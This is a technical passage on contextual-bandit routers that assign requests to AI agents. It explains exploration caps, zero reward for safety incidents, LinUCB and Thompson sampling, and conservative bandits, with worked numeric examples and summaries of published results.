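# Bandit routing among AI agents with capped exploration and zero credit for safety incidents

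## The routing problem and the two safety rules

An AI router is a program that decides which of several AI systems will handle each request. An operator can write its rules by hand or have it learn from the results of earlier requests. One way to have it learn is to treat it as a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses a system based on the request and receives feedback only on that choice. The design examined here has two safety rules. A policy limits how much traffic the router can use to try out systems, and a run that causes a safety incident earns no reward, however well it did the task.

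The routing problem is deciding which agent to hand a query to. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe an agent as a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the outcome and repeat. They consulted companies in mid-2026 and found few that deliberately connect agents into larger systems. When several agents do serve one product, a router typically passes the query to a specialist in a single hand-off, and often only one agent is active at a time.

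### Why let a router learn

An operator with three or four agents might well start with a fixed assignment, sending coding requests to one and refunds to another. *Symphony-Coord* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that learns such assignments, identifies three problems with fixed roles. Role labels are coarse, so two agents labeled "coder" may differ a good deal on the request at hand. The mapping stays fixed as the mix of requests changes. And when a good agent degrades or goes offline, the mapping provides no substitute.

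Amazon had a similar problem in customer service, where it routes contacts to human specialists according to the skills on record for each. *A Nonparametric Contextual Bandit with Arm-level Eligibility Control for Customer Service Routing* (Wen, Zeng and Liu, 2022) reports that those records depend on the quality of training and change in too many places for anyone to track. A router that strictly follows the records never uses results to correct them.

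The operator could instead train a router once, on a large comparison. Tsai and Tran (2026) call this full-information routing in *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB*. Several candidates answer the same training query, and the router learns from all their scores which one to prefer. The benchmark they use holds scores for 11 models on each of 36,497 queries, or about 400,000 scored answers. When the pool of models or the queries change, the router often needs new labels and new training. Such comparisons are harder to run with agents than with models that only answer questions, because outside a sandbox two agents cannot both issue the same refund.

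In Tsai and Tran's simulation, a router that learns on the job earned an average reward of about 0.59 to 0.61, on a scale that combines answer quality with cost. Always choosing the cheapest model earned 0.51 to 0.53, and choosing at random earned 0.31 to 0.33. The router spent about a third of what the highest-quality reference cost, but its answers were noticeably worse. For many queries the highest-quality choice was the best one anyway, which leaves a router little to add. Guan and colleagues' system beat the strongest competing multi-agent system by 1.0 to 4.7 points of average accuracy, but it also splits tasks into parts and puts answers to a vote, so the gain can't be credited to routing alone. Learning appears to give a real but moderate benefit, which should be largest where agents and requests keep changing.

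The two approaches can also be combined. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router that starts from full-information data and then either stays fixed or keeps learning from live traffic.

### One request through the loop

In one task from *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, a user wants the YouTube entries removed from the browser history. The router first encodes what it knows about the request as a list of numbers, the context vector x. Guan and colleagues build one vector for each candidate agent, with six entries: a constant, a similarity score between the task and the agent's declared abilities, and the agent's load, latency, reputation and availability.

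Next the router rules out ineligible agents. An agent without access to the browser cannot do this job, and policy may bar another from personal data. Wen and colleagues keep only the candidates with the highest eligibility scores, and lengthen or shorten that list as they gather evidence on whether the scores predict good outcomes. The learner then picks one of the remaining agents, a, using an algorithm that weighs estimated reward against uncertainty.

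The agent runs. A plain language model's run may be a single answer, but an agent works in a session of connected steps. vLLM is an open-source project that builds software for serving and routing models. Its *Session-Aware Agentic Routing* (2026) points out that a follow-up such as "continue" makes sense only in light of the earlier steps. Its *bench* (2026), a proposal for tests, lists what switching models mid-session can damage, from tool loops to privacy boundaries. To keep the accounting simple, a request from here on means one whole job, which one agent carries out from start to finish in a single run.

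When the run ends, the operator's software turns the outcome into a single number, the reward r. In *OrcaRouter*, the reward reflects response quality, cost and operational penalties. The reward can be delayed. Guan and colleagues store the context of each choice and compute its final reward only after the vote on the answers. The router then revises its estimate of the chosen agent's reward on requests like x and uses the new estimate when routing the next request.

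### Bandit feedback, exploration and regret

If the router gives the browser request to one agent, the data don't show how the other agents would have handled it. This is called bandit feedback. In round t, the router observes r(x_t, a_t), the reward of the chosen agent a_t on the request x_t, and no reward for any other agent. The name comes from slot machines, once known as one-armed bandits, which is why bandit papers call the options arms. A gambler in front of a row of slot machines learns what a machine pays only by playing it.

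The router therefore has two reasons to pick an agent. Exploitation means choosing the agent with the highest estimated reward. Exploration means choosing a different agent to learn more about it, and each such choice is an exploratory pick. A router that only exploits can keep passing over a good agent. Suppose a good agent fails three of its first five requests by bad luck. Its estimate falls to 0.4, the router stops choosing it, and there are no new runs to correct the estimate. Exploration provides those runs, but it gives some users an agent that currently rates lower.

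Regret measures what the router loses by not knowing the best agent from the start. Over N rounds, expected regret is

$$R_N = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( \mathbb{E}[r \mid a_n^*, x_n] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid a_n, x_n] \right)$$

where a_n is the agent that the router chose in round n and a_n^* the eligible agent with the highest expected reward on that request. If the best agent earns 0.9 on average on such requests and the router picks one that earns 0.8, regret grows by 0.1. The unit is reward, so a harm that leaves r unchanged leaves regret unchanged too.

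Guan and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that their selector's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per request shrinks towards zero. This guarantee applies only to the long run, and the selector could still perform badly in its first week.

### Incidents and ordinary failures

An incident is a run that breaks a stated safety rule or causes harm. An ordinary failure is a run that does not do what the user asked, and nothing worse. In the *OSGuard* task the browser also holds history from other sites, which the agent should leave alone. An agent can clear the YouTube entries as requested and wipe the rest along with them. Write Q for task quality, here 1 for success and 0 for failure, and I for the incident marker, which is 1 if an incident occurs and 0 if not. The browser task then has four possible outcomes:

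| What the agent does | Q | I |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the YouTube history only | 1 | 0 |
| Deletes the YouTube history and unrelated history | 1 | 1 |
| Deletes nothing and reports that it could not find the entries | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes unrelated history and leaves the YouTube entries | 0 | 1 |

Safety incidents can be common even in successful runs. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) includes a test in which models that handle images and text direct an embodied agent, such as a robot. GPT-5 had the highest success rate, but 40.99% of its runs were both successful and unsafe. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests tool-using agents in business software, shows the opposite pattern. Of 2,640 trials on tasks with explicit prohibitions, 91.2% broke none of them, and most failures came from required work that the agent left undone. Neither figure is an incident rate for live traffic, because both come from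 tasks with a safety condition or prohibition to test. Together, they show that an operator cannot infer an agent's incident rate from its success rate, or vice versa.

A run that stops because the model's provider is down is also an ordinary failure, as long as the agent left nothing half-done. vLLM's *research* issue (2026), a plan for learning from outcomes, proposes separate labels for task quality, provider failure, cost and delay, user feedback, and missing outcomes. It also says that a user's silence is not enough to show that an answer was good.

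A low incident count can also mislead. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, warns that a system may rarely violate a safety condition because it rarely acts, or because it fails before reaching the dangerous part of the job.

### The cap and the zero

The exploration cap is a limit on exploratory picks, set by policy rather than by the learner. When expressed as a share of traffic, it is written ε. *Conservative Contextual Bandits Beyond Linear Representations* (2025) notes that bandit algorithms can behave unpredictably, and often unsafely, early in learning, even when they would eventually find a good policy. The cap is meant to limit how many users are routed to an agent while there is still little evidence about it.

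Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which has to route each spoken request to one of many "skills", is a precedent. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Contextual Bandit Exploration* (Kachuee and Lee, 2022) describes a method that lets the operator limit exploration separately for each domain, with tighter limits for shopping than for music. Kachuee and Lee tested it on about 40 million logged samples from a commercial assistant, across 27 domains. They define exploration more broadly than the definition above, counting any departure from the routing policy now in production, even when the new policy chooses another skill because it rates that skill higher.

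Zero credit is the rule that a run with an incident gets reward 0 whatever its task quality:

$$r = Q(1 - I)$$

The zero-credit rule is meant to stop the router from learning to prefer an agent for successes that the agent gets by breaking rules. Benchmarks already score agents this way. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), which tests agents that use websites, counts a task toward its "Completion under Policy" measure only if the agent completed it without violating any policy. *SafeStage* multiplies success by one minus violation, which is the same formula in different notation. Both measures are used to grade agents afterward, not to route tasks. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) does include violations in a learning signal, by adding a penalty to the task reward for any recorded violation, but it trains the agent rather than a router.

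*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) divides work on safe exploration into two main approaches. One imposes safety as a constraint, while the other treats reward as the sole objective, so that safety matters as a condition for earning it. The zero-credit rule takes the reward approach. The exploration cap is a constraint, but it limits the number of exploratory picks rather than the harm they do.

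Each part of this design is documented, but no published system appears to combine a bandit router for agents, a policy cap on exploration and zero reward for incidents. The closest working system is probably the learning component of vLLM's Semantic Router. According to vLLM's *Router Learning adaptation, protection, experience, and recipe-learning roadmap* (2026), that component may change the selected model only inside an already validated set of candidates and within a "protection envelope", so safety limits the learner's choices and is not a term in its reward. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) describes a related method, which gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1 based on its recent record of kept contracts and policy events. An agent whose score falls below a threshold can lose capabilities or have its subtask sent to a verifier. Results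 for the separate parts may not hold for the combination, so much of the case for or against the design has to rest on reasoning and arithmetic.

### An invented example: Steady and Fast

The following example uses invented numbers. A router handles 10,000 requests a day and has two eligible agents. Steady is the incumbent, the agent that serves most of the traffic now. Fast is a newcomer with almost no record.

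| | Steady | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Success on incident-free runs, P(Q = 1) given I = 0 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Incidents per run, P(I = 1) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Exploration is capped at ε = 0.02, or 200 requests a day. While Steady has the higher estimated reward, Fast receives only exploratory requests, so it gets at most 200 a day. The zero-credit rule sets the reward for any run with an incident to 0, whether or not the run succeeds, so the example doesn't need a success rate for those runs.

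The router does not have this table, so it has to estimate both agents' rewards from the runs it observes. It begins with a long record for Steady and almost no record for Fast.

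## How a contextual bandit allocates requests

To choose between Steady and Fast, the router needs an estimate of the reward each agent would get on the request and a rule for when to try the agent with the lower estimate. Several router papers compare three such rules: epsilon-greedy, LinUCB and Thompson sampling. All three can work from the same estimates.

### Epsilon-greedy

For each request, an epsilon-greedy router estimates every eligible agent's reward and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below ε, the router explores by picking an eligible agent at random, each with the same chance. Otherwise it picks the agent with the highest estimate. When the reward arrives, the router updates the estimate for the agent it picked.

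The random draw can also pick the leading agent. With two agents and ε = 0.02, half of the 200 daily draws go to Steady, the leader, so Fast gets about 100 requests a day, and only those are exploratory picks. The router can log the exact propensity of each choice, which is the probability with which it made that choice. Here the propensity is 0.99 for Steady and 0.01 for Fast.

The operator knows in advance how much exploration there will be. But the lottery doesn't use anything the router has learned. Fast gets 100 requests a day whether it has had one run or 10,000, and an agent with a long record of failures would get as many as a promising one.

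### LinUCB

LinUCB, short for linear upper confidence bound, gives an agent extra credit for being uncertain. The router keeps two statistics for each agent a. The matrix A_a records what kinds of requests the agent has handled, and the vector b_a records how much reward it earned on them. If the context x has d entries, A_a has d rows and d columns and b_a has d entries. At the start A_a = λI, where I is the identity matrix (unrelated to the incident marker) and λ a small positive number, and b_a = 0. The router computes a score for each agent:

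$$s_a(x) = x^\top \hat{\theta}_a + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}, \qquad \hat{\theta}_a = A_a^{-1} b_a$$

The first term is the estimated reward. The second is the uncertainty bonus, which is large when the agent has handled few requests like x, and α sets how much the bonus counts. The router picks the agent with the highest score, observes r, and updates that agent's statistics only:

$$A_a \leftarrow A_a + x x^\top, \qquad b_a \leftarrow b_a + r x$$

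Take a context with just two entries, (1, 0) for a refund and (0, 1) for a browser job. Each diagonal entry of A_a then counts the agent's runs of one kind, plus λ, and each entry of b_a adds up the rewards from those runs. Suppose Steady has done 24 browser jobs and succeeded at 20, while Fast has done three and succeeded at all of them. With λ = 1 and α = 1, a new browser job gives these scores:

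| | Steady | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Entry of A for browser jobs | 25 | 4 |
| Entry of b for browser jobs | 20 | 3 |
| Estimated reward | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Uncertainty bonus | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Score | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Fast's estimate is 0.75 rather than 1 because λ pulls estimates based on short records towards zero. The bonus more than makes up for that, so Fast gets the job. If Fast fails, its entries become 5 and 3 and its score drops to 1.05, which still wins the next browser job. A second failure lowers its score to 0.91, and the next job goes to Steady. With α = 0.1, Steady would have won from the start, by 0.82 to 0.80.

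In this example, a browser job has no effect on an agent's estimate for refunds. Real context vectors overlap, so a result on one request also changes the estimates for similar ones. *OrcaRouter* describes each request with 424 numbers. Forty are hand-built features, such as length and formatting cues, and the other 384 come from a small language model that encodes the text. Guan and colleagues keep a single pair of statistics for all agents and put the differences between agents into x, so an agent's bonus depends on whether measures such as its load, latency and reputation are unusual. A new agent that resembles familiar ones on those measures gets almost no bonus, even if the router has never tried it.

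LinUCB is deterministic except for ties, so it keeps making the same choice until a reward changes the scores. If it takes an hour to check a run, the router in the example handles about 400 requests before the first result comes back, and every browser job among them goes to Fast. Guan and colleagues add a term to their regret bound for choices made while earlier rewards are pending, which stays small only if few rewards are pending at once.

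### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling uses the uncertainty in each agent's estimated weights to randomise the choice of agent. For each agent, the router draws one set of weights from a normal distribution centred on the current estimate, with covariance v²A_a⁻¹, where v controls the spread. It then picks the agent whose drawn weights predict the highest reward on x. Thompson sampling keeps the same statistics as LinUCB and updates them the same way.

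For the browser job above, with v = 1, Steady's predicted reward has mean 0.80 and standard deviation 0.20, and Fast's has mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.50. Fast's draw is higher about 46% of the time, so the router sends it roughly that share of browser jobs while rewards are pending. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the router picks the weaker agent less often.

Neither LinUCB nor Thompson sampling has a setting for the share of traffic that goes to exploration. That share depends on the data. An exploration share of 46% is far above the 2% cap in the example, so a policy cap has to override the algorithm.

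A router can also count uncertainty against an agent. *CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026) describes a system in which agents delegate subtasks to each other. The system sorts requests into a few coarse groups and records successes and failures for every agent, skill and group. An agent's score is its estimated success rate minus half a standard deviation. If both agents in the browser example start from a flat prior, Steady scores 0.77 and Fast 0.72, so Steady keeps the job.

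This penalty protects users from untried agents, but it can also shut out a good newcomer permanently. Qiao claims that regret grows only logarithmically, citing standard results for bandits. Those results don't apply to a rule that subtracts uncertainty from the score, because they rely on adding it, which makes the router return to agents it has little evidence about.

### Starting from offline data

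A LinUCB router with no data must send traffic to every agent, including the bad ones, before it can tell them apart. A warm start reduces this exploration. Since A_a and b_a are running sums, the operator can compute them from test runs and load them into the router before launch. *OrcaRouter* does this by running every candidate on the same prompts and updating each candidate's sums after every prompt.

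The operator must also decide how much the test runs should count. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) scales the offline statistics to count as a chosen number of observations, 1,164 in the main experiments. Suppose Fast has completed 5,000 runs in a sandbox. At full weight, these runs would make its bonus tiny, and live results would take weeks to correct a wrong estimate. If they count as only 50 runs, 50 live runs carry as much weight, and Fast collects those in less than a day.

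When an agent has no test record, Qiao starts with the agent's own declared confidence but gives it little weight, so that real outcomes soon override an inflated claim.

A router can also use offline data after launch. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on past data to predict the rewards of options that the router did not choose. In one version, a single learner pools these predictions with real rewards. The other version keeps a separate learner that uses only real rewards, and shifts weight to whichever learner does better. The paper tests both versions on two benchmarks at three levels of cost sensitivity. With linear models, the pooled version did worse than plain LinUCB in five of the six cases, and the separate version did better than LinUCB in all six. Offline predictions seem to be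 useful as long as the router can discount them when live results contradict them.

### Forgetting

Plain LinUCB gives a run from last year the same weight as one from this morning. If a provider changes the model behind an agent, the old runs describe an agent that no longer exists. Forgetting shrinks the old statistics before adding the new run. In Taberner-Miller's version the update becomes

$$A_a \leftarrow \gamma^{k} A_a + x x^\top, \qquad b_a \leftarrow \gamma^{k} b_a + r x$$

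where γ is slightly below 1 and k is the number of requests since the agent's last update. An observation loses half its weight after about ln 2/(1 − γ) requests. For γ = 0.997, the value in the experiments, that is about 231 requests. After 1,000 requests only 5% of the weight is left.

Shrinking A_a and b_a by the same factor doesn't change the estimate, but it lowers confidence in it. If Steady's entries for browser jobs fall from 25 and 20 to 12.5 and 10, its estimated reward stays at 0.80, its bonus rises from 0.20 to 0.28, and the next result moves the estimate almost twice as far.

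The discount clock counts all requests, not just the agent's own, so an agent with little traffic can't build up much of a record. At 10,000 requests a day, a half-life of 231 requests is about 33 minutes. Even with its full 200 exploratory requests a day, Fast would run only once in every 50 requests, and its discounted record would never be worth more than about seven runs. An operator who caps exploration would need a γ much closer to 1, or a clock that counts each agent's own runs. Any record of incidents that decays on the same schedule has the same problem.

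An agent with no traffic gets no updates, so Taberner-Miller also increases the agent's bonus as time passes since its last run, by a factor of up to about 14. The growing bonus eventually leads the router to try the agent again, whether or not the agent has improved.

If the router knew when agents changed, it could reset its statistics at each change. Guan and colleagues show that with M changes over T rounds, the bound on regret for such a router grows with √((M+1)T) instead of √T, so three changes would roughly double the bound. In practice nobody announces every change, and discounting older results is one way to handle changes without knowing when they happened.

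### Results when the router chooses among models

The best-documented comparisons involve routers that choose among language models, not agents. *OrcaRouter*, Continuum AI's report on its own product, tests ten models on RouterArena, a public benchmark with 8,400 queries and a score from 0 to 100 that combines accuracy with cost. Always choosing DeepSeek-chat, the best single model, scores 70.31. Four bandit variants learned from scratch on prompts from another benchmark, using only the chosen model's reward. Plain LinUCB and Thompson sampling scored slightly below DeepSeek-chat alone. A mix of LinUCB with epsilon-greedy scored 70.71. LinUCB after a phase of trying every model in turn did best at 70.74, less than half a point above DeepSeek-chat alone.

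The company's submitted router scored 72.08 after a full-information warm start followed by bandit training. It also had extra training prompts, so the warm start may not explain the whole gain. Its accuracy was 75.54%, compared with 70.27% for DeepSeek-chat, but it cost ten times as much per query. Two fits that used every model's reward for every prompt scored 73.54 and 74.05, though on their own training prompts. Choosing the best model for every query would score 80.72.

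Sridhar and colleagues isolate the effect of bandit feedback more cleanly, because they run LinUCB on the same data with and without the rewards of the models it did not choose. When LinUCB received only the chosen model's reward, utility was 0.04 to 0.08 lower, where utility is accuracy minus weighted cost and runs from 0 to 1.

Which exploration rule works best is much less clear. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, also compared all three. The scales in this table differ, so only comparisons within a column make sense:

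| | *OrcaRouter*, RouterArena score | Wei and colleagues, average score | Sridhar and colleagues, utility on RouterBench at low cost sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 70.71 | 0.656 | 0.606 |
| LinUCB | 69.81 | 0.617 | 0.628 |
| Thompson sampling | 70.00 | 0.643 | 0.651 |

Epsilon-greedy ranks first in two columns and last in the third. The choice among the three methods probably matters less than the features, the settings and the amount of data. Epsilon-greedy's exploration is easy to limit, and these results don't show that an operator who prefers it for that reason loses anything.

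Wei and colleagues report a much higher score, 0.743, for a neural network trained by policy gradient, which adjusts the probabilities of choices directly. They attribute the gap to the linear models in the three classic algorithms. But their own method still scored 0.740 with a linear final layer, so linearity can't be the main reason. Sridhar and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks, and linear Thompson sampling beat it in seven of nine comparisons.

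Rewording a prompt slightly can also change which model is chosen. *OrcaRouter* picked a different model for 16.7% of paraphrased prompts, because the top scores were often nearly equal. Breaking near-ties in favour of the model with the better average record cut this to 2.4% but lowered performance by 0.86 points.

Taberner-Miller tested how the router responds to changing conditions. The router chose among Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Large and Gemini-2.5-Pro on 1,824 benchmark prompts. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1, and each experiment ran 20 times. In the first test, Gemini's price fell almost to zero for 608 prompts and then returned to normal. The router moved traffic to Gemini while it was cheap, and average quality rose by 0.071 under the tightest budget. When the price went back up, the router's spending returned to within about 4% of its limit. A version with the same forgetting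 but no separate budget control spent 5.5 times the limit.

The second test lowered Mistral's quality to 0.75, about 18% below normal, with no change in price. At a medium budget, Mistral's share of traffic fell from 71% to 50%. Llama, the cheapest model, averaged 0.79, so half of the requests still went to a model that was now worse than Llama and cost more. After Mistral recovered, its share rose only to 54% within the remaining 608 prompts. The router responded to the change using rewards alone, but it adjusted slowly in both directions.

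For the third test, Taberner-Miller added Gemini-2.5-Flash without a warm start. When α is small and the other models have long records, the uncertainty bonus may never be large enough for a new model to get its first request. The router therefore sent Flash 20 requests unconditionally, then let LinUCB decide. When Flash was good and cheap, the router adopted it in all 80 trials, within about 142 requests. When Taberner-Miller made Flash bad, the router rejected it every time. Twenty requests were enough to judge average quality, but they are far too few to reveal a failure that happens once in 1,000 requests.

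### Results when the router chooses among agents

The evidence that learning helps is weaker for agents. Guan and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time and tested the variants on 100 medical questions. A single agent got 51% right, picking agents at random got 52%, and LinUCB alone got 73%. But a fixed rule that chose the agent whose declared abilities and past record best matched the question got 74%, without any learning during the test. Combining the shortlist with LinUCB gave 79%. The full system, which also splits tasks into parts, reached 86%, against 77% for the same system with fixed choices. With 100 questions, a five-point difference could easily be due to chance, and even a nine-point difference might be. Good descriptions of the agents seem to provide much of the benefit.

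Qiao tested whether a router should keep separate records for different kinds of work. On programming tasks, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91% and 90% on easy problems, but Claude led 57% to 38% on hard ones, a gap that a single score for "coding" would hide. The same pattern appeared on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, with one agent built for quick edits and another for work across a whole repository. A router with one score per skill resolved 8.4% of the issues that involved several dependent changes. Separate records raised this to 18.2%, Thompson sampling with separate records reached 15.6%, and the uncertainty penalty reached 24.8%.

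The penalty also did best in a simulation where the router met an unfamiliar kind of task. With the penalty, the router never sent the task to an untested specialist, whereas with Thompson sampling it did so 4.5% of the time. But the simulation gave the specialists a success rate of 35% and the generalist 40%, so its design favored caution. It didn't include cases where an untested specialist is the better choice, and in those cases the penalty would do harm.

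Qiao's results on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, are not usable as they stand. The paper reports an overall accuracy of 44.2%, but given its figures for the easiest and hardest levels, even a perfect score on the middle level would give only 40.4% overall. The sizes of the middle and hardest levels may have been swapped, but the paper's claims about the hardest level depend on the sizes as printed.

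In *FlyRoute*, Huawei researchers Li, Zhou and Wu (2026) instead use a language model as the router and give it a written profile of each agent, along with similar requests that the agent handled well. This is not strictly a bandit. During training, the router can send a query to several agents, and it adds up to two more to gather evidence, favoring those that look relevant but have short records. The same language model also grades the answers, and only good ones go into the profile, so an agent's failures show up there only as a lack of successes.

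Li and colleagues replayed 7,211 real developer queries in chronological order, routing them among four specialist agents. They tested routing accuracy on 1,298 other queries, measuring whether the choice matched a label for the right specialist, not whether the job was completed. Accuracy was 72.6% with short descriptions only, 78.0% with five examples per agent and 89.8% after the full replay. After 500 queries, targeted exploration had reached 84.1%, compared with 81.9% for epsilon-greedy and 81.1% with no exploration. By the end, epsilon-greedy and no exploration had both reached 88.5%. In this test, exploration mostly sped up learning and had little effect on final accuracy. Li and colleagues also explored far more than a 2% cap would permit.

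### When one choice affects the next request

*OrcaRouter* and Taberner-Miller replayed benchmark prompts; Qiao used benchmarks and simulations, as did Guan and colleagues; and Li and colleagues replayed logged queries. None of these five systems' results comes from live traffic. A contextual bandit assumes that the choice of agent affects the reward for the current request but not which requests arrive later or how hard they are. The experiments satisfy this assumption by design, since in a replay the next task is the same whichever agent handled the last one. They therefore can't show how a router performs when the assumption fails.

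A contextual bandit assumes that how it routes one request does not affect later ones. With agents, this assumption can fail in several ways. An agent's edits to a shared project remain for whoever works on it next. A user who gets a poor result may come back with a harder request, or not at all. Even without lasting side effects, sending many requests to one agent makes it slower to handle the next. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their one-step formulation was not designed for conversations with several turns, and an agent's work can take far more steps than a conversation. Treating a whole job as one request accounts for the steps within the job, but not for its effects on later requests.

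Suppose that 10% of Fast's coding runs leave a project in a state that makes the next request on it fail, whichever agent gets it. On a clean project, Fast succeeds 95% of the time and Steady 92%. The router credits Fast with 0.95 and counts the later failure against the next agent, which is usually Steady. In time it moves all the traffic to Fast. Every request then follows a Fast run, so Fast's success rate drops to 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%. But when the router tries Steady, it gets the same damaged projects and succeeds only 83% of the time. The router therefore keeps choosing Fast, although sending everything to Steady would have given 92%. The regret formula compares agents on each request as it arrives, so by that measure the router makes the best choice every time.

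Adding information to the context only partly helps. Guan and colleagues include each agent's current load, so their router can avoid a busy agent, but it doesn't account for how its own choice will make an agent busier. Full reinforcement learning can account for this because it estimates the value of the situation a choice leads to as well as the immediate reward. However, it needs more data, and the effects it has to learn may appear days later and be attributed to another agent.

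Epsilon-greedy lets the operator check for the problem, because the lottery sends Fast a random sample of requests while Steady is the incumbent. The operator can compare how often the next request on the same project succeeds after a Fast run and after a Steady run. In the example, the success rates would be about 83% and 92%. With 100 Fast runs a day, the gap would be distinguishable from chance within a few days. Plain LinUCB doesn't allow as clean a comparison, because it chooses agents by the type of request, and the projects may differ too. The check would miss damage that surfaces in another project or only after several more requests.

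An operator who finds such an effect can wait longer before recording the reward, so that a failure on the next request counts against the agent that caused it. Until then, the router has to rely on old estimates. In the example, a one-day delay means the router makes 10,000 more choices before the first result arrives.

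## What an exploration cap limits

In the example of Steady and Fast, exploration gets 2% of traffic, or 200 requests a day. That sounds exact, but an operator can attach a limit to several different quantities, and each one leaves something open:

| What the cap bounds | Setting for Fast | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an exploratory pick on one request | 0.02 | How long the trial lasts |
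| Newcomer's share of traffic | 200 runs a day | When in the day the runs happen |
| Total number of trials | 1,000 runs | How quickly the router gets through them |
| Kinds of request open to trial | Looking up data, but no payments or deletions | How many runs of the permitted kinds |
| Permitted loss against the incumbent | 2% of Steady's reward | Harm that doesn't lower the reward |

If the router explores with probability 0.02 on every request and always picks Fast when it explores, Fast gets 200 runs on an average day and between about 170 and 230 on most days. This rule doesn't end the trial, so after 100 days Fast has had about 20,000 runs, with 20 expected incidents.

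A daily share limits how many requests go to Fast each day, but not how quickly they go. Requests arrive at about seven a minute, so a router that sends them all to Fast uses up the day's allowance in half an hour. If checking a run takes an hour, 200 users get Fast before the first result comes back. A limit of eight runs an hour would prevent this and provide almost as much evidence.

A cap of 1,000 total runs lasts five days at 200 runs a day and limits Fast to one expected incident, however long the policy stays in force. Once those runs are used up, somebody has to decide whether Fast gets more. Taberner-Miller's router also used a fixed total, but as a minimum, since it had to send 20 requests to a new model.

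Restricting the kinds of request mainly affects how bad an incident can be. Kachuee and Lee, for example, set tighter limits for shopping than for music. An operator of agents could let Fast look up orders but not issue refunds. The router then gets no direct evidence about how Fast handles refunds, and a good record on lookups may not predict it.

### Enforcing a share on LinUCB

No setting of LinUCB's bonus weight α fixes the share of exploration, so the operator has to enforce the cap from outside the learner, with a counter. For each request, the router finds both the agent with the highest LinUCB score and the agent with the highest estimated reward. If they are the same agent, it gets the request. If they differ, choosing the first would be an exploratory pick, and the router makes that pick only if

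$$E + 1 \le \varepsilon n$$

where E is the number of exploratory picks so far and n the number of requests, including this one. Otherwise it serves the agent with the best estimate. With ε = 0.02, the first exploratory pick can come at request 50 and the second at request 100. Both counts should restart regularly. If they don't, 100 quiet days build up an allowance of 20,000 picks, and the next newcomer could use it all at once.

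The counter gives the exploration allowance to whichever requests arrive first after it refills, and LinUCB's choice involves no randomness, so the log has no useful propensities. A random draw before the counter is checked solves both problems. With probability ε the router follows LinUCB, and otherwise it picks the agent with the best estimate. Exploratory picks are then spread over the day, each with a known propensity. The counter still enforces the cap if an unlucky series of draws calls for too much exploration. Whenever it blocks exploration, the router has to log the newcomer's propensity as zero.

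Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, use a softer method. Each agent has a target share c_a and a running tally Q_a, which the router updates after every request:

$$Q_a \leftarrow \max(0,\; Q_a + \mathbb{1}\{a \text{ chosen}\} - c_a)$$

The router subtracts ηQ_a from each agent's estimated reward and picks the agent with the highest result. With a target of 2%, each run by Fast adds 0.98 to its tally Q_a, and each request sent to another agent subtracts 0.02, so it takes 49 of those requests to offset one run.

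This holds the share in the long run, because an agent can never exceed its target by more runs than its tally, which has a fixed upper bound. The limit is looser at the start. Suppose the router applies the penalty to the LinUCB scores from the browser example, 1.25 for Fast and 1.00 for Steady, while results are pending. With η = 0.5, the value in the experiments, Fast gets its second job after only 12 or 13 other jobs. The gaps then widen towards 49. A newcomer's first runs have the least evidence behind them, so a safety cap needs the strict counter.

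### Limiting the loss instead of the traffic

A company may care less about how many requests go to a newcomer than about what the trials cost. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, study a company that wants to explore new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at every point in time. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extend the idea to choices that depend on context. Their baseline is the company's current strategy, which in the example means sending everything to Steady. Let κ be the fraction of the baseline's reward that the operator is willing to lose. After every round t, the router must satisfy

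$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_{a_i} \ge (1-\kappa) \sum_{i=1}^{t} r_{b_i}$$

where r_{a_i} is the expected reward of the agent that the router chose in round i and r_{b_i} that of the baseline's choice.

The router can't check this directly, because it doesn't know Fast's expected reward. Kazerouni and colleagues' algorithm, CLUCB (conservative linear upper confidence bound), checks a worst case instead. It first finds the agent with the highest upper confidence bound, as LinUCB does. It then uses that agent only if

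$$\sum_{i \in B} r_{b_i} + \min_{\theta \in C_t} \theta^\top \Big( \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i + \phi_t \Big) \ge (1-\kappa) \sum_{i=1}^{t} r_{b_i}$$

and otherwise uses the baseline. B is the set of earlier rounds that went to the baseline, S the set of earlier rounds that went to an optimistic choice, and φ_i the features of the request and agent in round i. C_t is the set of reward weights that are still plausible given the data. The first term is therefore reward already secured, and the second is the lowest plausible total from all the optimistic choices, including the one now under consideration.

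For an untried agent, this rule amounts to a traffic cap. If Fast's reward could be as low as 0, the condition with κ = 0.02 allows one Fast run for every 49 Steady runs, which is 2% of traffic. Unlike a fixed cap, CLUCB allows Fast a larger share as the lower bound on its average reward rises. The share is 4% when the bound is 0.50, 15% at 0.80 and 92% at 0.90. Above 0.9016, which is 98% of Steady's 0.92, there is no limit.

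Kazerouni and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, CLUCB satisfies the constraint in every round and its regret is

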